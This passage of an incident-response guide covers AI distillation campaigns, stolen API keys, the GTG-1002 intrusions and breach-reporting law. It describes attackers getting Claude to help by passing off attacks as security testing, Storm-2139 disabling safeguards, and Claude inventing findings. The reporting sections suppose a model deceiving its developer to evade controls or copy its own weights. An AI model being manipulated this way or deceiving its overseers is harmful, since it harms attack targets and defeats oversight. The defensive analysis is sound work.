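The averages differ so much that no single per-account usage limit would catch all of these campaigns. Moonshot's accounts averaged five or six questions a day, fewer than many office workers ask.

### What the US government alleges

On 23 April 2026, the White House set out its position on distillation campaigns in National Science and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4). According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The administration promised to share information about the campaigns, help companies coordinate, develop best practices and explore ways to hold those responsible accountable. In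 *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) called these measures reasonable but too weak to stop Chinese laboratories, and thought export controls on chips would do more.

NSA, CISA and the FBI published their technical account on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), joint advisory AA26-251A. The agencies asked US AI companies to take three steps immediately: detect unusual prompts, accounts and usage; subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers; and share intelligence with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers.

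The agencies state their accusations as fact, but some of their conclusions are inferences. They say the Chinese government "likely" knew, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they present no direct evidence of state direction. They also call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

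Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but they include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions of V3, but that wouldn't explain the dates the agencies give. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can use without an account. These errors don't disprove the main accusation, but a company should check the advisory's details before using them as evidence against a particular customer.

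### Is the distillation threat overstated?

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Uren reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations of intellectual property theft "pure slander".

One argument for scepticism is that American companies do this too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. Lichtenberg (2026) places the February accusations in a long debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls it already supported.

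The volume of data is sometimes small compared with what a model is trained on. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 150 million tokens, about 0.001% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek says it first trained V3 on. They could still matter in a later stage of training, since DeepSeek reported using only about 800,000 examples to fine-tune R1. The total that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba is about a thousand times larger than DeepSeek's, so this objection is much weaker in Alibaba's case.

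There is fairly strong evidence that someone used these models on a large scale without permission. Google and OpenAI reported similar campaigns, and Just Security traces the observations to Microsoft researchers in 2024. However, all these companies have an interest in the outcome, and outsiders cannot inspect their logs. It is much less clear how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models.

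People also disagree about the danger to the public. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Meserole (2026), testifying for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said that distillation adds to the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. A provider can act before these questions are settled, because it can close accounts that break its terms without proving which company ran them or how much that company gained.

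### Stolen access and Storm-2139

When thieves use a customer's API key, their requests come from the same account as the customer's own. Suspending the account would punish the victim, so responders should revoke the stolen key, give the customer a new one and help find out how the old one leaked. They should act quickly, because Sysdig, a cloud security company, estimated in 2024 that this kind of theft could cost one victim more than $46,000 a day.

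Microsoft dealt with a group it calls Storm-2139, which ran a business built on such keys. According to Microsoft, the members collected customer credentials accidentally exposed online, used them to get into AI services including Azure OpenAI, and disabled some of the safeguards. They then resold the access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sorted the network's participants into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users.

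Microsoft said it found the stolen keys in use in July 2024. It revoked the access it knew about and in December sued ten unnamed people in a US federal court. The court let it seize a website central to the operation. Members of the group then blamed one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

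The case suggests dividing the work between two teams so that neither has to wait for the other. One team revokes keys within minutes to protect customers, and the other keeps evidence on the resellers for a lawsuit or criminal case that may take months.

### Attacks on third parties and GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It attributed the group to the Chinese state with high confidence. The operators had got Claude to help by falsely presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six key decisions in each intrusion. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and then spent ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, warned affected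 organisations and worked with the authorities.

Several security researchers were unconvinced. They complained that the report had no indicators of compromise (addresses, file hashes and other traces that defenders can search for), so nobody outside could check its claims or look for the same attacker. Critics also pointed out that the group relied on common open-source tools and that few of its attacks succeeded. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes invented findings, including passwords that did not work. The company also had to correct a claim that the system had made thousands of requests per second, when it had made thousands in total, often several per second. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that people seeking "regulatory capture" were frightening the public with dubious studies.

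Outsiders cannot verify the 80% to 90% figure, as the critics say. But an organisation under attack needs a warning however much of the work AI did, and the missing indicators would have helped it search its own systems. A playbook should include preparing a list of indicators that the provider can send to targets before it publishes anything.

Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers more operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDEZ, a US radio station, quotes Anthropic as saying that AI directly executed or orchestrated most of them. These claims also come from Anthropic, so they do not provide the outside confirmation that critics wanted.

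Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), also at Anthropic, analysed 832 accounts linked to malicious cyber activity. Their results suggest that neither an attacker's technical sophistication nor the number of techniques they use reliably shows how dangerous they are, because an unskilled attacker can get a model to supply the skill. Responders should therefore base severity on what the attacker has reached and whom they could harm.

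### Linking the accounts

Analysts usually start with a few accounts they have confirmed as abusive, then look for others linked to them by payment details, infrastructure, timing or prompts. Each kind of link can have an innocent explanation.

| Evidence | Published example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | DeepSeek's alleged accounts shared payment methods | A university pays for thousands of students with one card |
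| Infrastructure | Anthropic matched IP addresses and request metadata | Customers share an office network or a privacy service |
| Timing | Traffic rose and fell together across accounts | Companies schedule large jobs for the same hour |
| Prompt content | Alibaba's alleged accounts all sent the same fixed instruction | Customers use the same app or copied a popular template |

The fixed instruction for Claude to reveal its reasoning allowed Anthropic to tie more than 3,500 accounts to one operation, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). It was strong evidence, much stronger than a shared network address would have been.

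Analysts can also link too many accounts. If one account shares a payment card with a second, the second shares a network with a third, and the third uses a popular template, analysts who follow every link can soon connect a distiller to much of the customer base. A sensible rule is to add an account to the group only when two different kinds of evidence tie it to accounts already confirmed. Analysts should record that evidence for each account, because someone may later have to defend the ban.

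The provider can block a cluster of accounts before identifying the organisation behind them. Identification helps with a lawsuit or a public accusation. Anthropic traced some accounts to DeepSeek researchers through request metadata and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

### Why alerts alone cannot justify mass bans

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' warning signs, including round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that quickly reach their usage limits, and sudden changes in identifying metadata. An automatic detector can look for such signs, but most customers are honest, so even an accurate one will wrongly flag many of them.

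Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 20,000 are abusive. Its detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. That gives 19,000 correct alerts and 49,900 false ones, so only about 28% of the alerts are right. If *q* is the share of accounts that are abusive, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of legitimate accounts it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are right is

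$$\frac{qs}{qs+(1-q)f}$$

For 95% of alerts to be right, the detector would have to flag only about 0.01% of legitimate accounts, a fifty-fold improvement. Reviewing all 68,900 alerts by hand isn't practical either, because at ten minutes each they would take one person more than six years of full-time work.

A second piece of evidence helps more. Suppose 80% of the abusive accounts the detector catches share a payment method with a confirmed abuser, but only 0.1% of the wrongly flagged accounts do.

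| Rule for a ban | Abusive accounts banned | Legitimate accounts banned | Share of bans that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert alone | 19,000 | 49,900 | 28% |
| Alert and payment link, with 0.1% of wrongly flagged accounts linked | 15,200 | About 50 | 99.7% |
| Alert and payment link, with 5% of wrongly flagged accounts linked | 15,200 | 2,495 | 86% |

The last row may be closer to reality, because the two kinds of error can occur together. A university's heavy use may trigger the detector, and if one student sells access, thousands of others share a card with an abuser. A rule that looked almost perfect would then ban about 2,500 innocent customers and still miss 4,800 abusive accounts.

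This is why the provider needs an appeals process before it bans accounts in bulk. If half of those 2,495 customers appeal and each case takes 20 minutes, the reviews would take about ten people a week, not counting appeals from real abusers. The reviewers should not be the analysts who chose the accounts. If they find that a rule caught a whole university, the incident commander should restore every account caught by that rule, even if its owner never appealed.

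### Estimating the scale

Executives will want to know how big the campaign is before they approve disruptive action. Responders should report the number of accounts and exchanges, the dates, and the abilities or targets involved, and separate confirmed accounts from probable ones. Anthropic's figures for Alibaba show why responders should also define what they are counting. It reported over 25,000 accounts in June and over 3,500 in September, although the two counts cover overlapping periods. They may describe different groups of accounts, but a reader cannot tell from the totals.

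Responders can also estimate how many accounts they have missed. If one method finds *a* accounts, another finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{ab}{m}$$

Suppose a team finds 1,200 accounts through payment records and 900 through prompt matching, with 600 on both lists. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of 1,800. The team has found 1,500 different accounts, so about 300 are probably still hidden. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. It assumes that the two searches are independent. If both tend to find the same carelessly run accounts, the true total will be higher.

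### Block now or watch for longer?

Immediately blocking the first accounts limits the harm but alerts the operator that the abuse has been noticed. Watching for longer can reveal more of the network, but the operator keeps collecting outputs in the meantime.

In an invented case, a distiller runs 4,000 accounts that together send 500,000 requests a day, and responders have found 1,600 of them. If they block those now and need ten days to find the others, the remaining 2,400 accounts send another 3 million requests. If they watch for three days, find 3,600 accounts and block them together, the distiller sends 1.5 million requests during the watch and 350,000 from the remaining 400 accounts over the following week, for a total of 1.85 million. But if the watch lasts longer than about five and a half days, blocking immediately would have allowed fewer requests.

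The calculation assumes that the operator opens no new accounts. Anthropic found that proxy services replaced banned accounts. When that happens, the main benefit of watching accounts is learning to recognise their replacements.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was active and before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic gained a rare view of how a campaign develops, but it has not said how long it watched or how many of the 13 million exchanges took place in that time. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether what it learned justified allowing those exchanges.

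The incident commander should approve any observation period in writing, stating the specific question it is meant to answer and when blocking will start automatically. An analyst should monitor the accounts throughout and have authority to block them at once if the aim turns out to be worse than distillation. Responders can also lower usage limits for all new accounts during this period, which slows the distiller without singling it out.

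Leaving accounts active to watch them is much harder to justify when they are attacking someone, because the provider would be accepting harm to people who haven't agreed to it. Anthropic's response to GTG-1002 suggests a compromise. It banned the accounts it had already identified while it continued to map the operation.

### Acting on the whole cluster

Once the commander decides to act, responders should act against every confirmed account at the same time. If they work through the list over a week, the operator can shift traffic to the remaining accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that some distillers switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. A provider that also sells its model through cloud platforms and resellers therefore has to agree with them on when to act.

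Before then, engineers save the logs, prepare one list of the accounts, keys and payment methods to disable, and check it against the list of critical customers. The strength of the evidence should determine what happens to each account. Responders can suspend accounts with strong links, ask those with weaker links to verify their identity, and keep the rest under observation. Ankura reports that Anthropic now bans accounts from resellers and unsupported regions if they fail verification.

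The agencies also suggest leaving suspected distillers' accounts open but making the answers less useful for training. According to Help Net Security, a provider might limit the depth of the reasoning, vary the style or secretly send the requests to a weaker model. Once it has confirmed malicious distillation, it could alter the answers further. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes so that these groups' tests remain valid.

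The secrecy is meant to stop distillers from noticing and changing route, but it also means that legitimate customers can't appeal, because they don't know their answers are being degraded. In the example above, a provider that degraded answers based on an alert alone would give worse service to 49,900 legitimate customers. SecureWorld warns that heavy users may now wonder whether this is happening to them. Degraded answers could also reach people outside the campaign, such as Moonshot's customers, if Moonshot did forward their questions to Claude.

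The benefit may not last either, since the agencies say distillers check output quality for signs of such countermeasures. A provider should use secret changes only on confirmed clusters, never introduce errors that could hurt someone who relies on the answer, and review the decision every few days.

Measures that apply to every account don't require the provider to decide which ones are suspicious. Anthropic encrypts and summarises Claude's internal reasoning, according to Ankura, so a stolen transcript is less useful for training another model. The agencies also mention differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to outputs, but more noise makes the model less accurate for every customer.

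### Watching for the campaign's return

The operator will probably come back after the bans, so analysts should search new accounts for the payment details, infrastructure and prompts that identified the old cluster. They need to check every model the provider offers. Infobae reports that Z.ai first tried to extract the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model, found its defences too strong, and moved to the older Opus 4.6.

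Responders should also close the route used to obtain the accounts. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people had exploited these most often to set up fraudulent accounts. The team can then compare the campaign's daily volume with its level before the bans. If the volume recovers within a week, the operator can still get new accounts, and the incident should stay open.

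### Warning victims and other providers

The people who need a warning depend on the kind of campaign. The owner of a stolen key needs to know which key it was, when the thieves used it and how to dispute the charges. The target of an attack needs the indicators and a contact who can answer questions. A distillation campaign may also expose people's private information. According to Exame, Anthropic said that some of the exchanges it observed contained sensitive information about individuals and multinational companies, and that it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers where their questions were going. Anthropic has no direct relationship with those customers, so it may have to rely on a public warning.

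Other providers can use indicators such as IP addresses, domains, query volumes and timing patterns to find parts of the same campaign on their own platforms. Each indicator needs a date and a level of confidence, because an address a distiller used in May may belong to an ordinary customer by August. Anthropic says it shares such indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, and that partners' observations helped confirm some of its attributions. SecureWorld notes that competing laboratories have no established industry-wide mechanism for sharing indicators, and that the agencies did not specify who should run one or what legal protection its members would have.

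An organisation that only uses someone else's model should find out in advance what help the provider would give. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, suggests asking AI vendors how they detect and respond to account abuse and data extraction. A customer should also ask whom to call if its key leaks, how quickly the provider can revoke the key, and whether the provider can cap spending on the account in the meantime.

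## Who must be told, and how quickly?

Warning customers and other providers is often voluntary, but reporting to the authorities may be a legal duty. Each law has its own definition of a reportable incident and its own rule for when the deadline starts to run. The same theft of weights may require a report within a day in Europe and none in California. Before an incident, the legal team should work out which laws apply and list the deadlines, recipients and contact details in the playbook.

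### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations.

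The Act does not set a deadline in days for these reports, but the 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) does. The deadline depends on what the model's involvement led to.

| Result | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | Within 5 days |
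| A death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The provider then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports cover the timeline, the harm, the model's part in the chain of events, the root cause and any corrective action. Signatories must also look for incidents in outside sources, such as news reports and research papers, and give users and downstream developers a way to report them.

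Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. A provider that has not signed still has the duty in Article 55 and must show another way that it complies. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the rules have covered newly released models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have a separate reporting duty under Article 73, on a later timetable.

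### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since adopted its definition of a reportable incident, and their laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026).

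The table draws on the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
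| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | Same | Same |

All three laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started training, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. These developers must report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four situations:

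- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

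A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

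The "reasonable belief" wording in New York and Illinois means a developer cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. The playbook should therefore tell responders to record when they learned each important fact.

The report is short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a plain description. The forms in all three states also cover whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the states may share them with other government bodies.

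In New York and Illinois, a large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but these penalties do not apply to them.

A single federal report may eventually satisfy all three states, since each law lets developers follow a suitable federal standard once the state designates one. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of the report, and Illinois would accept only a standard that also required independent audits.

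### General duties that also apply to AI

Most organisations that use AI will never train a frontier model, but they may well have duties under privacy, cybersecurity or securities law.

| Law | Whom it covers | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU privacy law) | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, to the data protection authority |
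| NIS2 (EU cybersecurity directive) | Important services, including cloud providers | A significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours and a fuller report in 72, to the national response team or authority; final report a month later |
| DORA (EU rules for finance) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major technology incident | Four hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware, to the financial regulator |
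| US securities rules | Companies with publicly traded shares | A material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after deciding that it is material, in a public Form 8-K |
| CIRCIA (US infrastructure law) | Larger organisations in critical sectors | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident and 24 for a payment, to CISA, once the rule is in force |

The GDPR has applied since 2018, the US securities rule since December 2023 and DORA since January 2025. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, but the 72-hour deadline applies unless that becomes law. NIS2 takes effect through national laws, and several countries missed the October 2024 deadline for passing theirs, so companies need to check the law in the country where they have their main EU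 base.

The reporting duty under CIRCIA begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for that rule and moved its target to May 2026. The playbook should mark this duty as inactive until the legal team confirms a start date.

A firm that handles personal data for a customer usually reports incidents to that customer, who then reports to the authority. Likewise, an outsourced SOC needs a contractual deadline for telling its customer about an incident, because the customer may have only hours to act.

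### Must a developer report a theft that has hurt nobody?

If a hacker copies a frontier model's weights and nobody is known to have been hurt, the developer doesn't have to report the theft under the three state laws, because a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury.

The billion-dollar threshold probably doesn't apply either. Although the laws count intangible property and a leading model may well be worth more than $1 billion, the model itself must have done something, such as evading its developer's control, and here a person copied the files. A fall in the company's share value doesn't count as property damage, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The incident could be reportable if the model deceived its developer to copy its own weights, since deception that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk must be reported even if nobody is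 hurt.

The 24-hour rule also has a gap. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death, but a theft becomes a critical safety incident only after someone has been hurt. A developer that learns the thieves are planning an attack next week may therefore have no duty under these laws to warn anyone, though it should still call the police.

European rules reach further. A company that signed the EU code should report the theft within five days. The code expressly includes the exfiltration of weights, so signatories would be unwise to rely on the slight ambiguity in its five-day category. That category concerns breaches that a model's involvement "led to", and a stolen model is the target of the breach. A company that did not sign could argue that it has no such duty, because the Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to people, critical infrastructure,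 fundamental rights, property and the environment, but does not mention stolen weights.

NIS2 may set an even shorter deadline. For cloud providers and some other digital services, an EU regulation from 2024 treats an incident as significant if it could cause the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets. Closely guarded weights should normally qualify as trade secrets. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet may count as a cloud provider, depending on how it offers the service, so its lawyers should settle this in advance.

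The GDPR applies if the weights contain personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If someone could extract information about real people from the stolen weights, the theft may be a personal data breach. Developers can test whether this extraction is possible before an incident and keep the results with the model's record.

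### Is distillation reportable anywhere?

None of these laws mentions distillation. The operator of a distillation campaign never gets access to the weights, so the states' provision on stolen weights doesn't apply. Under NIS2, the campaign would count as an incident only if it compromised data or a service, and a provider could reasonably say that its service worked as intended.

A duty to report may also arise indirectly. If the operator used stolen customer accounts and could read the customers' earlier conversations, the GDPR may apply. A listed company might have to disclose a campaign that investors would consider important, but only if it also meets the securities rules' definition of a cybersecurity incident, which requires an unauthorised event that jeopardises the company's systems or the information in them. It is debatable whether using thousands of fraudulent accounts to ask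 ordinary questions would meet that definition.

| Law | Weights stolen, nobody hurt | Model tampered with, nobody hurt | Distillation campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes, within five days | Yes, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably not |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | No | No |
| NIS2, if the company is covered | Probably, as a theft of trade secrets | Yes, if it could cause serious disruption or loss | Doubtful |
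| GDPR | If the weights reveal personal data | If it exposed or altered personal data | Only if it exposed personal data |
| US securities rules | If material | If material | Open to argument |

This leaves most decisions about reporting distillation to providers. Governments may therefore learn about distillation campaigns mainly from companies with their own reasons to publicise them.

### A worked timeline for a weight theft

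This example uses an invented developer with customers in the EU and the US. Its European base is in Belgium, its shares trade in New York, it has signed the EU code, and its lawyers have concluded that it counts as a cloud provider under NIS2. The theft happens in March 2027, when all three state laws are in force. Times are in UTC.

| When | What the company learns | Clock that starts | Report due |
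|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 09:00 | 150 GB has left a server that holds weights, and an engineer cuts the connection | None yet, but the team notes the time | None |
| Monday, 15:00 | The logs confirm that an intruder copied weights | NIS2 and the EU code | NIS2 early warning by Tuesday 15:00 and fuller report by Thursday 15:00; EU code report by Saturday 6 March |
| Tuesday 2 March, 11:00 | The company had fine-tuned the model on its users' conversations, and tests recover some names | GDPR | Friday 5 March, 11:00 |
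| Wednesday 3 March | Executives decide that the theft is material to investors | US securities rules | Tuesday 9 March |
| Friday 12 March, 10:00 | Police report that someone used the stolen model in an attack that injured a hospital patient | California, New York and Illinois | New York and Illinois by Monday 15 March, 10:00; California by 27 March |

The early warning on Tuesday can be brief. Under NIS2, the company has to state whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Thursday's report adds a first assessment of severity and any indicators of compromise. By then, the company may still not know how the intruder got in, and it should say so rather than delay the report.

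The GDPR deadline is the easiest to get wrong. The company learned on Tuesday that the model could reveal personal data, but a regulator might argue that it could have learned this on Monday by checking the model's training record. It would be safer to send the privacy report with the NIS2 report, by Thursday at 15:00. If the theft is likely to put people at high risk, the company must also tell them without undue delay.

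The rules require executives to judge whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay", so they cannot postpone the securities filing by putting off that decision. The filing is public and may alert an intruder who is still inside the network. The company can leave out technical details that would hamper the response, but it can delay the filing only if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Responders should therefore try to remove the intruder's access before the filing date.

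The state deadlines start running 11 days after the theft, when the company learns of the injury. If the police also think another attack is imminent, the company has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. The injury may also start a new deadline under the EU code.

The developer's customers have their own reporting duties. A European bank that relies on the model may have to report within hours if the developer takes the service offline. The developer should tell such customers what it knows as soon as it can, even though its own report is not due until the next day.

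### Correcting the first report

First reports are often wrong. In this example, Thursday's report might describe a partial theft, because 150 GB is much less than the model's 1 TB. Five days later, engineers find the intruder's compression program and conclude that the 150 GB was probably a complete copy.

The process for correcting a report differs slightly between regimes. The GDPR allows organisations to supply information in stages. Under NIS2, the final report is due a month after Thursday's notification and must include the likely root cause, but the company should correct any important mistake sooner. If required information was missing from a listed company's original Form 8-K, the company must amend the form within four business days of the information becoming available. The three states allow developers to file an amended report.

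The corrected report should state what changed, when the company learned it and what evidence supports it. The company should also keep every earlier version. This record may matter later because all three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. To reduce the need for corrections, the company should separate confirmed facts from suspicions and give ranges, such as "between 15% and 100% of the model".

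Everyone who reports the incident should work from the same agreed record. Otherwise, the privacy team might tell a regulator that the intruder took 150 GB while the securities lawyers tell investors that the company lost the whole model.

The EU code's final report is due 60 days after the company resolves the incident, but after a weight theft the company may never recover the stolen copy. It could end up sending updates every four weeks for years unless it agrees with the AI Office on what counts as resolution.

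### Voluntary sharing with the US government

Organisations may want to share more than the law requires, especially about distillation. In January 2025, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between CISA and industry, published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* to guide voluntary sharing. CISA says about 150 specialists helped shape it, partly through two exercises. A company that uses the playbook must still file any report the law requires.

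The playbook has two checklists. One is for suspicious activity or a new attack method that a company notices before it has an incident of its own. The other is for a known incident or vulnerability, and includes how the company found it, which AI systems it affects and what the company has done so far. A company could copy these items into its own playbook and fill them in as the investigation proceeds.

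The sender marks each report with the Traffic Light Protocol, a common set of labels for limiting who may see information.

| Marking | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the named recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | Those people, and the organisation's clients who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
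| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A strict marking protects the sender but can keep the report from people who could act on it. If a provider marks a list of a distiller's network addresses TLP:RED, CISA cannot pass it to another provider that could search for them. The first provider could instead send two documents, with the addresses under TLP:GREEN and its customers' details under TLP:RED.

CISA may check the report against other information, add context, warn possible victims, coordinate a response with its partners or publish an alert. The playbook does not commit CISA to any particular action or deadline, so a company that needs urgent help should call its contacts directly.

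The playbook covers cybersecurity but not AI safety topics, such as harm a model causes without a security breach. Its scope includes stolen weights, tampered packages and stolen API keys. It may not cover a customer who uses a valid account to get help with a weapon, and the provider would need a different contact for that case, such as the police.

### The law that protects companies when they share

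Companies hesitate to share incident data because doing so could expose them to lawsuits or regulatory action. The playbook relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to reduce these risks. The Act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, exempts such sharing from antitrust law, and shields the shared information from public records requests. It also limits how regulators may use the information against the company. In return, the company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat.

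These protections depend on Congress renewing the Act. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, but Congress revived it that November until 30 January 2026 and later extended it to 30 September 2026. Before sharing anything now, the legal team should confirm that Congress has renewed the Act again. If not, information shared while the Act was in force remains protected, but new reports are not protected.

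Even when it is in force, the Act may not cover every distillation campaign. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaches a consumer's terms of service or licence. A campaign that uses stolen cards and hijacked accounts involves more than such a breach. It is less clear whether the exclusion would apply to a company that paid for its own accounts and broke only the rule against training on outputs, and this might depend on whether its agreement was a consumer one.

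### Is there an AI information-sharing centre?

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which competitors warn each other about attacks. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the Department of Homeland Security to set one up for AI. There is little sign that it operates yet, and SecureWorld has remarked on the lack of an industry-wide mechanism.

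The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, but this does not help a hospital or a small company that fine-tunes open models. Such organisations can use their industry's information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), as water utilities do with WaterISAC, and should name a contact there in the playbook.

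### OpenAI's late notice to the Australian government

A warning can take months to arrive. The access that OpenAI reported to the Australian government in 2026 happened in June. OpenAI discovered it in August, notified the government on 10 September and acknowledged the lapse in October.

The government therefore heard about the access at least ten weeks after it happened, and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI discovered it, depending on when in August that was. Even a 10-day delay would miss a 72-hour deadline. OpenAI would have met California's 15-day limit only if it discovered the access on or after 26 August.

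Those limits are useful for comparison, but they may not have applied. Access that injures nobody is generally not a critical safety incident under California's law, and the laws in New York and Illinois were not yet in force. General breach laws mostly require the organisation whose systems or data are affected to report, and it cannot report a breach it doesn't know about.

A company's playbook can close this gap with its own rule. For example, it could require the incident commander to warn the owner of any outside system within 24 hours of confirming unauthorised access, whether or not a law requires it. The warning needs to include only the time of the access, the system affected and a contact who can answer questions. OpenAI acted faster in July, when it asked Hugging Face to replace stolen credentials on the day its responders found them.

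## How is the work divided with an outsourced security operations centre?

When an organisation outsources its security operations centre, the provider's analysts may be the first to notice a theft of model weights, and the only people on duty when it happens, but they may not know what the stolen file is. The customer has to tell them in advance which files contain model weights and decide what they may do in response.

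### What the provider does

The customer's machines, cloud accounts and login system send their logs to a central tool, usually a security information and event management (SIEM) system. According to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), this tool correlates the logs, checks them against rules and produces alerts for analysts to sort. A rule might flag an account that logs in from a new country and then downloads more than usual. Engineers maintain the tool and connect new systems to it.

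Analysts usually work in tiers. At Kocho, which sells these services, tier 1 normally handles initial monitoring and passes incidents to tiers 2 and 3 within agreed times. The higher tiers also hunt for hidden threats and guide the customer's response.

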